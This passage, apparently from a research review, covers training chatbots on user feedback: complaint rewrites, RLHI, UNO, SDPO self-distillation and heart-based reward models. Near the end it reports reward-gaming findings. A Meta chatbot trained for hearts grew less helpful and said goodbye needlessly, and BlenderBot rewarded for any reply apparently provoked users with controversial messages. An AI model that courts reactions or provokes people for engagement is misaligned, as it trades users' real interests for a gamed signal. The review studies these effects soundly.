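| LMSYS: random requests, from scratch | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.9 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS: complained-about requests, from scratch | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS: complained-about requests, complaint rewrites | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
| WildChat: praise and complaint labels only | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| WildChat: random requests, from scratch | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
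| WildChat: complained-about requests, from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| WildChat: complained-about requests, complaint rewrites | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training Mistral on GPT-4o-mini's answers produced by far the largest gains, whether or not the training used complaints. Mistral's WildBench score rose from −19.0 to 56.2 when it was trained on answers to random WildChat requests, without any complaints. This is distillation, in which a weaker model learns from a stronger one's output, and it has little to do with users' feedback.

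Choosing requests that had led to complaints made less difference. It raised Vicuna's MT-Bench scores a little and lowered Mistral's, and it did not raise any WildBench score. Liu and colleagues write that this choice helped in three of the four MT-Bench comparisons, but their table shows an improvement in only two.

The last two rows for each collection show the effect of the complaint itself, since the requests are the same kind and only the rewriting differs. On MT-Bench, the complaint raised three of the four scores, by up to 0.55 points, and left the fourth almost unchanged. Vicuna scored highest, 6.86, with complaint rewrites from WildChat, compared with 6.38 for from-scratch answers to complained-about requests and 6.19 for answers to random requests.

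On WildBench, the complaint lowered all four scores. With WildChat data, Mistral fell from 51.7 to 31.8, below the 56.2 it reached with random requests. Vicuna scored lower than it had before any training. Liu and colleagues checked whether their scoring prompt was responsible by rescoring the WildChat versions of Vicuna with WildBench's own prompt. The version trained on complaint rewrites still scored lowest, at 0.1 compared with 4.6 and 4.8 for the others.

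#### Praise and complaints as bare labels

The rows marked "labels only" come from KTO, a simpler method that doesn't use pairs or rewrites. It makes the answers that users praised more probable and the ones they complained about less probable. Vicuna gained almost nothing from this on MT-Bench and lost 2 to 5 points on WildBench. Mistral changed little with LMSYS-Chat-1M data. It improved considerably with WildChat data, perhaps because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the praised answers there, but it still scored well below the versions trained on GPT-4o-mini's answers.

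A complaint label may work better when the bad answer is paired with a good one. *DRIFT* (2025) uses the answer the user complained about as the rejected answer and takes the chosen answer from the current model. With WildFeedback's data, this outperformed two other preference-training methods on WildBench and AlpacaEval 2. The method uses the fact that the user complained but not the content of the complaint, because no model rewrites the rejected answer.

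### Why the complaint can make training worse

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for the split between the benchmarks. One is that targeted corrections help with easy questions but not hard ones. The other is that complaints often reveal a wish the user had not stated, so training on the rewrites teaches the model to guess at such wishes. Suppose someone asks for a cover letter, then complains that it doesn't mention their two years in Spain. The rewrite mentions Spain, but the request in the training example doesn't. A model trained on thousands of such examples may learn to add things nobody asked for. This may do little harm on a short, open question, but WildBench's requests are long and explicit, and a model that departs from them loses points.

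The reward model's scores fit this second explanation. The complaint rewrites scored much higher when the model was shown the complaint, so they had evidently followed it, and much lower when scored as answers to the original request. No experiment has tested the explanation directly. One test would be to separate the complaints that point out an error from those that ask for something new, and train on each group separately.

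The old answer may also be part of the problem, since a model that edits a weak draft may keep the draft's structure and some of its mistakes. GPT-4o-mini saw the old answer when it rewrote in response to a complaint but not when it wrote from scratch, so the two conditions differ in more than the complaint.

Some of the "complaints" were probably not complaints. In the dense test from the previous section, only about 30% of the messages the detector labelled as complaints were complaints, though the dense scores are unreliable. If the shop owner's next message is "Now do the same for April" and the detector labels it a complaint, the rewritten answer to the question about March will give a formula for April.

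#### Judges that miss real corrections

The automatic judges may also be wrong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave rewriting models the same flawed answer with and without feedback. They first planted errors in good answers, for example by deleting the condition from a database command so that it erased every user account instead of only the inactive ones. Gemini 3 Flash repaired 96% of the answers with feedback and 86% without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B repaired 78% with feedback and 43% without it.

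They then looked only at cases where the answer written with feedback fixed the error and the answer written without it did not, and had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge which was better. It picked the fixed answer 81% of the time when Qwen3-8B had written both, but only 55% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash had. The errors that Gemini 3 Flash missed without feedback were apparently also hard for the judge to detect.

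With 1,000 complaints from real conversations, feedback raised the share of resolved problems from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B. A problem counted as resolved if a language model rated the rewrite as doing what the user had asked. When only the version with feedback resolved the problem, the judge preferred that version just 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B. These figures are weaker evidence because nobody knew the right answers, and the language model's verdicts on whether problems were resolved agreed poorly with a person's (a kappa of 0.24, against 0.81 for the planted errors).

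The planted errors show that complaints can contain information that a capable model lacks, and that automatic judges sometimes don't give higher scores to answers that use it. The GPT-4 judge in the training experiments may have had the same weakness. But that weakness doesn't easily explain the results on WildBench, because the same judge gave the complaint-trained models higher scores on MT-Bench. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested only the rewrites, without training a model on them.

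### When a model rewrites its own answers

A developer can avoid the stronger teacher by having the assistant rewrite its own answers. Liu and colleagues didn't do this because the models in the public logs were old and poor at using feedback. Two later systems do, but only one of them, Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI), includes a from-scratch control.

Jin and colleagues developed RLHI at Meta, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the model to be trained and to write the new answers. They took users' requests and follow-ups from WildChat but replaced ChatGPT's answers with Llama's. This kept ChatGPT's writing out of the training data, but users' complaints still referred to the answers that had been replaced. If ChatGPT had ignored a word limit and Llama respected it, the complaint would make no sense.

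They also defined feedback broadly. GPT-4o labelled 26.5% of all user messages as renewed attempts with feedback. In one example, a user asks what wearing a hood means in an invented world, then asks how different social classes there see it. The second question may be a complaint that the first answer was too narrow, or just a follow-up. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same lead author, used a different scheme for conversations between paid participants and newer models. It classed only 2.9% of user messages as renewed attempts or revisions and 57% as extensions of the earlier task.

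RLHI trains with DPO on pairs of rewritten and original answers. Each request comes with a short description of the user's tastes, drawn from their other conversations. A reward model filters out any rewrite that scores below the original. The control uses the same procedure, except that Llama writes its new answers without seeing the old answer or the follow-up.

| Test | Before training | Rewrites from scratch | Rewrites using the follow-up |
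|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out WildChat users | 32.5 | 46.3 | 52.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 20.9 | 34.7 | 35.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | 21.8 | 31.0 | 38.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 21.3 | 50.0 | 51.2 |

The first row shows how often OpenAI's o3, acting as the user, preferred the model's answer to ChatGPT's original. The follow-ups helped, but the control accounts for 13.8 of the 19.5 points gained. On Arena-Hard and the length-adjusted version of AlpacaEval 2, the control accounts for about 96% of the gain. The follow-ups made a bigger difference to the unadjusted AlpacaEval 2 score, probably because they led to longer answers.

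A model can probably improve so much by training on its own fresh answers because a reward model selects which ones to train on. Without this filtering, RLHI's gains shrank from roughly 20 points to about 3. The control removes the stronger writer, but much of the improvement still depends on an outside model's judgments.

RLHI's follow-ups didn't do the damage that complaints did in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Its filter removes some harmful rewrites, and its description of the user's tastes includes part of what the user wanted but didn't say, so the model has less to infer. DPO may also have helped, since Jin and colleagues found it worked better than supervised fine-tuning on the same rewrites. The experiments differ in too many ways to say which of these mattered most. The test also favoured RLHI, because o3 had a description of each user's tastes and could score answers higher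 for matching them.

Other results from Jin and colleagues lack the from-scratch version as a control. Ten people preferred the trained model to the original Llama 72.6% of the time. In a test on mathematics, simulated users pointed to the first wrong step in 10,000 faulty solutions without correcting it. Training on Llama's revisions raised its average on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. However, human experts had already marked the errors for the simulated users, and real users with a maths problem often can't find the errors themselves.

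Jin and colleagues compared two training sets of equal size, one from 1,268 users and the other from only 10. The first set, with a few conversations from each user, gave better results.

### Choosing which complaints to learn from

The second system, UNO, comes from Wang, Su and colleagues' *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) and is meant to identify which complaints are safe to train on. The model first turns each complaint into general rules. For instance, when a user asks what a technical term in a news report means, the rule is to explain such terms for readers who may not know them. The model then revises its answer to follow the rules, and a program groups similar requests and rules into clusters.

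Next, the model predicts what rules a good answer should follow, without seeing the log. Wang and colleagues call the distance between its prediction and the rules from the complaints the "cognitive gap". If the gap is small, the users want roughly what the model predicted, and UNO trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that leaves the main model unchanged, on the pairs for that cluster. If the gap is large, the complaints may contain valuable information that the model lacks, or they may be noise, and the researchers argue that a system that improves itself cannot tell which.

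For those clusters, UNO trains a critic to predict what users would complain about. When a new request arrives, the main model drafts an answer, the critic comments on it, and the main model revises it. UNO also tests each adapter and uses a critic instead if the adapter's answers don't beat the original model's often enough. With Qwen3-8B, six of the twelve clusters ended up with a critic.

The main test used MemoryBench, in which a language model plays the users and reacts to each assistant's own answers. The researchers compared UNO with ordinary fine-tuning and DPO on the same rewritten answers. The scores combine several datasets, so they are comparable only within a row.

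| Model and task | Before training | Fine-tuning | DPO | UNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, short request, long answer | 74.4 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, short request, short answer | 72.4 | 75.0 | 72.9 | 76.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, long request, long answer | 63.4 | 62.2 | 61.7 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, long request, short answer | 46.9 | 48.8 | 47.1 | 50.0 |
| phi-4, short request, long answer | 66.7 | 67.0 | 67.2 | 70.7 |
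| phi-4, short request, short answer | 72.2 | 70.4 | 71.9 | 73.2 |
| phi-4, long request, long answer | 57.1 | 55.6 | 52.5 | 57.8 |
| phi-4, long request, short answer | 46.5 | 39.0 | 32.6 | 52.6 |

Ordinary fine-tuning and DPO each made the model worse in five of the eight rows, in one case by almost 14 points. So training on every complaint rewrite is risky even when no stronger model is involved. UNO improved on the untrained model in every row, but the improvement was statistically significant in only four. It also beat the other methods when the researchers trained on 1,200 real WildChat conversations and used a reward model to judge the results.

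Wang and colleagues found that measuring the cognitive gap first mainly saves computing power, because the later test of each adapter catches the failures anyway. Grouping the complaints into clusters mattered more. Without clusters, Qwen3-8B's score for long answers to short requests fell to 71.0, below the untrained model's 74.4.

UNO has no control in which the model revises its answers without the complaints. Wang and colleagues recognise that learning from feedback is hard to tell apart from distillation when the logs come from other models. MemoryBench avoids this problem because each model learns from reactions to its own answers and writes its own revisions. But UNO also writes two candidate revisions for each training example and keeps the better one, and its critics give the model a second try at some new requests. Either step could improve the answers even if the complaints contained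 nothing useful.

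## Using the model's own hindsight as the teacher

UNO and RLHI both have a model write new answers, and both need a way to discard the bad ones. A simpler method keeps the answer already in the log and has the model score it again with the user's follow-up message in view. Training then raises the probability of tokens that score better on the second pass and lowers the probability of those that score worse. This requires no rewriting, complaint labels or reward model. In the first experiments on real logs, it improved four models, mostly by small amounts, but when a second group tried it on similar logs, it made two models worse.

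### Scoring one answer twice

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues call the method self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). Self-distillation here means training a model to answer as it would if it had already seen the follow-up message.

For each logged exchange, a program runs the model over the conversation and the logged answer, and records the probability the model gives to each token of that answer. The program then adds the follow-up to the user's request, describes it as a future user message, tells the model to use it as a guide, and runs the model over the same answer again. The training signal for each token is the difference between the two logarithms:

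signal = log p(token given history and follow-up) − log p(token given history)

Both probabilities also depend on the earlier tokens of the answer. If a token's probability falls from 0.30 to 0.03, its signal is log(0.03/0.30), or about −2.3, and training makes the token less probable. If the probability rises from 0.30 to 0.60, the signal is about +0.7. If it stays the same, the signal is 0.

Training brings the model's ordinary probabilities closer to its hindsight probabilities, so that it behaves as if it had already read the follow-up. The researchers hold the hindsight probabilities fixed during each update. Otherwise training could move the hindsight probabilities toward the ordinary ones instead, by teaching the model to ignore what users write.

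In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a YES or NO answer. The assistant replies "YES, water is wet." and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." With the objection in its context, the model should still give YES a high probability, but it should also give a high probability to ending the answer there, so the comma should get a negative signal. The later words may get a weaker negative signal, because "water is wet" is a natural continuation once the comma is there. A preference pair would have marked the whole answer as worse, including the correct YES.

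The method comes from work on programming and science problems. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) show the signal for each token in a small program that Qwen3-8B wrote to list the numbers from 1 to n. When they told the model not to include n, most tokens had a signal near zero, and the negative signals appeared where the range had to change.

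Follow-ups unrelated to the answer mostly don't need to be filtered out, because they have little effect on training. In the 24 exchanges that Kleine Buening and colleagues examined, the signals were close to zero when the next message was unrelated, such as a multiplication question after a request for an email. When a user asked for a more formal rewrite of an email, informal words such as "Hey" and "Quick" got strongly negative signals.

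### What the theory does and does not prove

Kleine Buening and colleagues also derive a link between the signal and the user's hidden reward, a number for how much the user values an outcome. Their result rests on two assumptions, which they describe as clearly idealized:

- Users choose follow-ups according to reward. The probability of a message is proportional to how common it is after such a request, multiplied by e^r, where r is the reward of sending it after that answer.
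- The model follows Bayes' rule exactly, treating the follow-up as evidence about which answer came before it.

Under the second assumption, the signal for a whole answer equals log p(follow-up given request and answer) − log p(follow-up given request). Substituting the first assumption and averaging over the follow-ups a user might send gives

average signal = R − log Z

Here R is the average reward for that answer, and Z is the average of e^r over the messages that usually follow such a request. Because Z depends on the answer, a higher signal doesn't always mean a higher average reward. Suppose one answer gives a reward of 5 whatever the user writes next, and another gives −5. Then log Z is 5 for the first and −5 for the second, so both get a signal of 0.

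The formula can also reward a bad answer for drawing complaints. Suppose a bad answer raises the chance that the user replies "That's wrong" from 20% to 80%. A model that follows Bayes' rule will give the bad answer a higher probability after seeing the complaint, because the complaint is more likely to follow that answer. The answer's signal is log(0.8/0.2), about +1.4, when the user complains and −1.4 when the user doesn't, which averages about +0.8, so the model would learn to repeat the bad answer. Under these assumptions, the average signal can never be negative, because it measures how much an answer changes what users say next, whether or not they like the answer.

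SDPO can work in practice because the prompt tells the model to use the follow-up as guidance. The model then treats a complaint as an instruction, which the proof doesn't describe. Real users also break the first assumption, since many leave without replying and others change the subject or complain because they are in a bad mood. Even if follow-ups tracked reward perfectly, that reward would only reflect what the user values, so a formula with a hidden error would be rewarded if the user thanked the model for it. Experiments are therefore needed to show that the method works.

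### Results on real conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on conversations from WildChat that *WildFeedback* had already selected for signs of feedback. About 14,000 of them had at least one follow-up, which gave around 50,000 exchanges. The original answers came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so each model learned from reactions to another model's answers. The logs lacked the probabilities needed to correct for this.

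The table gives scores before and after training. IFEval uses a program to check whether answers follow explicit instructions. The "hard" part of ArenaHard-v2 covers mathematics and coding, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning. The two Olmo models are the same model at different stages of training.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard-v2, hard | ArenaHard-v2, creative | MMLU-Pro |
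|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, by far the largest gain, but lost 1.2 points on the hard ArenaHard prompts. The researchers suggest that smaller models interpret follow-ups less reliably. They chose the learning rate for all four models by trying four values on Qwen3-4B, which may have favoured that model. The Olmo models changed little. Their gains on IFEval, which has 541 prompts, amount to about two prompts for one model and one for the other.

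Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B directly on GPT's logged answers lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9 and its IFEval score from 81.9 to 73.2, so the models' improvement did not come from copying those answers.

The choice of conversations mattered. When trained on the same number of random WildChat conversations, Qwen3-8B gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval instead of 2.6, and its hard ArenaHard score fell by 0.6 instead of rising by 1.5. SDPO can run without a feedback detector, but the better results came from data that a detector had filtered.

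#### A second group's attempt

In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues ran SDPO as a baseline on 15,000 exchanges from the training set Peng and colleagues built from WildChat. After SDPO training, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 44.5 to 41.8 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 82.6 to 79.8 on IFEval. Ministral3-14B's scores on the same benchmarks fell from 63.8 to 60.8 and from 65.9 to 63.5. Both models also lost almost 2 points on MMLU-Pro.

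Their repeat of the experiment used fewer exchanges than the original, selected them differently, and trained only an adapter. They also had less reason to get the best results from a rival method. But the learning rate and the number of passes over the data matched the original, and the losses are larger than the variation between their five runs. Until someone finds out which difference matters, the gains in the first table are weak evidence that SDPO would help on a new set of logs.

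### What the model must already be able to do

SDPO doesn't need a stronger model as the teacher because the user supplies the missing information, as the shop owner did by explaining that the question was about money. This avoids the problem, described in the previous section, that improvements may come from a stronger model's writing.

Relying on the model's own hindsight also limits what the method can teach. If the model had never learned about SUMIF, the complaint might still make COUNTIF less probable, but some other wrong formula would take its place. When the model misunderstands a follow-up, training reinforces the misunderstanding.

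Hübotter and colleagues found signs of this limit on coding problems, where the feedback was error messages and failed tests. They compared SDPO with a standard form of reinforcement learning that uses only whether a solution passed. SDPO's advantage grew with model size, but it did worse than the standard method with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) describes a related method in which a model writes hints about its own failed attempts. About a third of the hints were wrong or empty, and the researchers do not claim that the method helps when the model can't diagnose a failure even in retrospect.

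The limit might loosen during training because the teacher and student are the same model and can improve together. In Hübotter and colleagues' main coding set-up, the initial teacher (the model with feedback, before training) solved 42.5% of problems. After training, the model solved 48.3% without feedback.

However, they trained and tested on the same problems and held back only some of the test cases. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used separate problems for training and testing. On the unseen problems, SDPO changed three models' scores by −2.5, −0.5 and −9.9 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning raised them by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6 points. SDPO had mostly taught the models to solve the problems they trained on.

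A student model's improvement also doesn't show that the teacher's extra information caused it. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) trained models on mathematics with teachers that saw a worked solution and teachers that saw only the problem. Teachers that saw only the problem often worked as well or better. The largest gains came when the teacher reasoned at length before answering and the student did not, so the student was mainly gaining the benefits of that reasoning.

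For conversations, a fair control would give the model a follow-up from someone else's conversation, with the same instruction to use it as a guide. Kleine Buening and colleagues don't report a training run with this control. The near-zero signals in their examples suggest that random follow-ups would have little effect, but those were only a few illustrative cases.

#### Reactions that contain no directions

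A reaction like "Thanks, looks good" is evidence of an answer's quality, but it contains no information about what to change. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore combined hindsight training with a reward of +1, 0 or −1 for each reaction. Three simulated users shared one small model. One wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, one wanted detailed grading and one wanted friendly comments. The researchers counted how many sessions it took for the model's first reply to suit a user three times in a row.

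| Training signal | Average number of sessions |
|---|---|
| Hindsight only | 29.7 |
| Reward only | 14.1 |
| Both | 10.3 |

Adding hindsight to the reward helped, but hindsight alone was slow. The simulated users had simple preferences, such as wanting grading comments to be at least 100 tokens long, so the methods might rank differently with real users.

Wang, Chen and colleagues also found that a few tokens had extreme differences between their two probabilities, which made training unstable. In this experiment, they limited each difference to between −1 and +1, so the drop from 0.30 to 0.03 would count as −1 instead of −2.3.

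### Limiting each lesson to the cases where it applies

SDPO trains the model to act on a follow-up without seeing it. In the email example, a request for a formal rewrite makes "Hey" less probable in other people's work emails too, even when they want a casual tone. *RLVF* (2024) is an early study of this problem, which its researchers call overgeneralization. They used 100 pieces of feedback that each applied only in some contexts, and trained models to follow the feedback there and ignore it elsewhere. Their method greatly reduced misuse of the feedback and made the models only slightly worse at following it where it was relevant. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, covers a related problem called leakage, in which a model learns shortcuts from information it won't have in use.

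*Different Feedback, Different Updates* applies the idea of scope to ordinary logs. The model first splits each follow-up into separate points. It then compares each point with the original request and gives it one of three labels:

- **Fix:** every fully valid answer to the request must satisfy the point. A factual correction is an example.
- **Spec:** the point is compatible with the request, but a valid answer could leave it out. Making a pasta recipe vegan would be a Spec.
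- **Null:** the point gives no reliable direction for improving the answer. An unrelated request for a poem is an example.

With Qwen3-8B, 19% of the points in the real conversations were Fix, 43% were Spec and 38% were Null. Only the Fix points justified a change to the model's default behaviour.

Li and colleagues train one adapter, the Generalist, with SDPO on the Fix points alone. They add a second term to the training objective, weighted half as much as the hindsight term, to keep the Generalist close to the original model. If hindsight lowers a token's probability from 0.30 to 0.03 and the other tokens keep their relative probabilities, the best compromise between the two terms is a probability of about 0.07.

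A second adapter, the Specialist, learns from the Spec points. It reads the request and the Generalist's answer, then outputs either KEEP, or APPLY with a short instruction that the Generalist uses to revise its answer once. The Specialist should suggest a change only when something in the request or the answer supports it. For example, a plain request for pasta should not produce a vegan recipe. In one case, the Generalist had written an email asking a manager for comments on a dashboard, and the Specialist suggested a shorter opening and two bullet points so that a busy manager could scan the email.

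The table compares models trained on the 15,000 real exchanges.

| Model and test | Before training | SDPO | Generalist only | Generalist and Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 44.5 | 41.8 | 47.0 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, IFEval | 82.6 | 79.8 | 84.4 | 86.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU-Pro | 62.3 | 60.5 | 62.2 | 62.2 |
| Ministral3-14B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 63.8 | 60.8 | 64.3 | 66.4 |
| Ministral3-14B, IFEval | 65.9 | 63.5 | 67.3 | 69.7 |
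| Ministral3-14B, MMLU-Pro | 52.3 | 50.5 | 52.2 | 52.2 |

The selective method turned SDPO's losses into gains on the first two tests and left MMLU-Pro almost unchanged. It is less clear whether limiting the scope of each lesson caused this. To test it, the researchers trained the Generalist on Fix and Spec points together, without a Specialist. Compared with training on Fix points alone, Qwen3-8B dropped from 47.0 to 44.6 on AlpacaEval and from 84.4 to 82.9 on IFEval, as the theory predicts, but Ministral3-14B rose by 0.3 points on both. Every version kept the term that holds the Generalist near the original model, so that term may account for part of the improvement over SDPO.

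The clearest evidence of overgeneralization comes from a version of the Specialist trained without examples of KEEP. IFEval scores fell to 72.2 for Qwen3-8B and 57.6 for Ministral3-14B, well below those of the untrained models. A Specialist that had learned only to suggest changes apparently made the models break instructions they had previously followed.

With the normal Specialist, Ministral3-14B revised about 12% of its AlpacaEval answers and none of its MMLU-Pro answers. The researchers don't compare this with letting an untrained model revise the same answers, so some of the gain may come from having a second try.

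The labels are also imperfect. A stronger model that checked samples from the real conversations agreed with 83% to 85% of the labels. Much of the feedback was hard to use. Only 50% of the real conversations began with feedback that was relevant, informative, specific and actionable, compared with 97% in MemoryBench, whose users are simulated. The gap remained when the researchers matched the two sets by type of task, so tests with simulated users probably make learning from feedback look easier than it is.

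## Training a model to earn favourable reactions

Hindsight training gets little from reactions that contain no directions, such as a tap on a heart icon. A developer can still use these reactions by training a reward model to predict them and using its scores in reinforcement learning.

Meta has published two projects of this kind. In the first, users gave the chatbot up to 28% more hearts, but it also became less helpful and started saying goodbye for no reason. In the second, engineers decided that users' reactions were too easy to exploit and based the model's main reward on paid annotators' judgements.

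### Fitting a reward model to hearts

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked with Meta AI, the company's general-purpose chatbot. Its users can press and hold on an answer to give it a heart, and they do so for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers collected a million answers, each with up to ten turns of earlier conversation, and labelled an answer 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it didn't. They then trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B, to output the probability p of a heart. The training minimises the binary cross-entropy loss, where s is the label:

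loss = −[s × log p + (1 − s) × log(1 − p)]

If the model predicts a 10% chance that an answer will get a heart, the loss is 2.30 when the answer gets one and 0.11 when it doesn't. The loss is large whenever the model confidently predicts the wrong outcome, whether that is a heart or no heart. If 3 in 1,000 answers of some kind get hearts, the average loss for those answers is lowest when the model predicts a 0.3% chance, so the model learns how often each kind of answer gets a heart.

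A random sample of a million answers would have included only about a thousand hearts, so Han and colleagues raised the share of hearted answers to 10%. This inflates the scores (a score of 10% corresponds to a real chance of about 0.1%) but doesn't change the ranking of answers.

Each heart also applies to a single answer, with no other answer for comparison, and the user may have been reacting to something earlier in the conversation. To test the effect of having no comparison, Han and colleagues took a public set of preference pairs and randomly discarded one answer from each. A reward model trained on the remaining answers was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better answer in new pairs than one trained on the full pairs. But annotators had compared the two answers before labelling them, so their labels were probably cleaner than hearts.

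#### What a missing heart means

The loss treats every answer without a heart as a failure, although most satisfied users never press anything. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, split the probability of a reaction, such as copying the answer, into two parts:

P(reaction) = P(user likes the answer) × P(user reacts, given that they like it)

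Suppose users like 50% of recipes and copy 60% of the ones they like. They like 90% of comforting messages but copy only 5% of those. Users then copy 30% of recipes and 4.5% of comforting messages, so a reward model trained on copying would score recipes far higher, even though users like the comforting messages more.

The researchers' correction trains a second model to estimate how likely users are to react, and uses both models to estimate how many silent users were satisfied. They tested it by simulating reactions from the known ratings in three datasets. The share of the variation in ratings that the reward model explained rose from 12% to 31% on one dataset, from 15% to 52% on another and from 55% to 79% on the third.

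Treating silence as dislike is evidently harmful, but it is less certain that the correction would work on real logs. A log shows only the product of two probabilities: that a user likes an answer, and that a user who likes it reacts. A copying rate of 30% could mean that users like half the answers and copy 60% of those, or that they like all of them and copy 30%. Telling these cases apart requires further assumptions. In the simulations, users reacted to at least a tenth of the answers they liked, but real users probably give hearts to a far smaller share.

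Some of the bias cancels out in reinforcement learning. Han and colleagues' method compares four answers to the same prompt, so it makes no difference that recipes attract more reactions than comforting messages. But a bias toward one style of answer remains, because the four answers can differ in style.

### Choosing which reaction to reward

An earlier experiment showed that the choice of reaction matters a great deal. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) used 3.1 million messages that Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had sent to the public in 2022 and early 2023. They trained a separate classifier to predict each of several reactions, such as whether the user would reply at all or reply joyfully. Without changing the bot's weights, they then had it write 20 candidate replies and selected the one that one of these classifiers scored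 highest.

Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with the original bot's. In the table, the lead is the percentage of comparisons the chosen replies won minus the percentage they lost. GPT-3.5 judged whether replies were controversial or unfriendly.

| Reaction rewarded | Lead over original | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original bot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replies | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
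| User writes at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| User writes at least 5 words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| At least 5 words, not negative | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| At least 5 words, positive | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| At least 5 words, joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

When any reply counted as success, the bot became more controversial and no better liked. Pang and colleagues suggest that it was provoking people into answering. Rewarding joyful replies halved the share of controversial messages. The percentages appear to come from 200 replies for each signal, so the difference between 12.5% and 9% unfriendly is only seven replies. The contrast between rewarding any reply and rewarding joy is much larger. The crowdworkers' favourite version was also one of the two most unfriendly, so their preferences alone would not have revealed the problem.

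Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave them tended to come back. Among new users, a share of hearts that was 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. For thumbs-up the figure was 5%, and a higher share of thumbs-down was associated with 7% lower odds. The analysis controlled for first-day use of the chatbot, but the hearted answers may not be what brought people back. People who like a product may both give more hearts and return more often.

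### Adding hearts to helpfulness and safety

Han and colleagues trained a larger model, Llama 3 70B, with the reward model for hearts and two others, for helpfulness and safety, that were trained on paid annotators' preferences. Each reward model scored answers to its own set of prompts, and a weight determined how much each set counted. Helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight for hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers, and training moved it toward the one with the highest score, with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model.

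| | Hearts weight 0 | Hearts weight 0.1 | Hearts weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from users, compared with weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers on safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Harmless requests refused | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The first row comes from an A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version. Since only 0.1% of messages get a heart, a 28% increase means about 280 more hearts per million messages. Han and colleagues' figures give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 37% for the larger gain and 1% to 19% for the smaller one. They treated every prompt as independent, but one user can send many, so the true intervals are probably wider and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

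The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Answers became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but hardly changed in length.

#### What the heart predictor could and couldn't predict

The reward model predicted hearts well. Han and colleagues used it to score the answers that ten earlier versions of the chatbot gave to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often live users gave hearts, so the reward model is useful for screening a new version before release.

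None of those ten versions had been trained directly to earn hearts, so the correlation doesn't show that the scores stay reliable once a model is trained to raise them. In the A/B test, the scores stayed fairly reliable. The average score rose by 18% and 33% for the two heart-trained versions, while actual hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%.

A reward model can predict hearts well without recognising good answers. Han and colleagues found that theirs was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. The experiment supports the claim that training on pooled reactions makes a model please its users more, but gives no evidence that it corrects the model's errors.

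#### Lower helpfulness and needless goodbyes

Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as about 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the other. Those percentages are hard to interpret because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. If the scores are raw, the formula in the first section converts the other version's gap of 0.25 into a 56% chance that annotators would prefer the answer from the model trained without hearts. For the moderate version, with a gap of 0.07, the chance is 52%.

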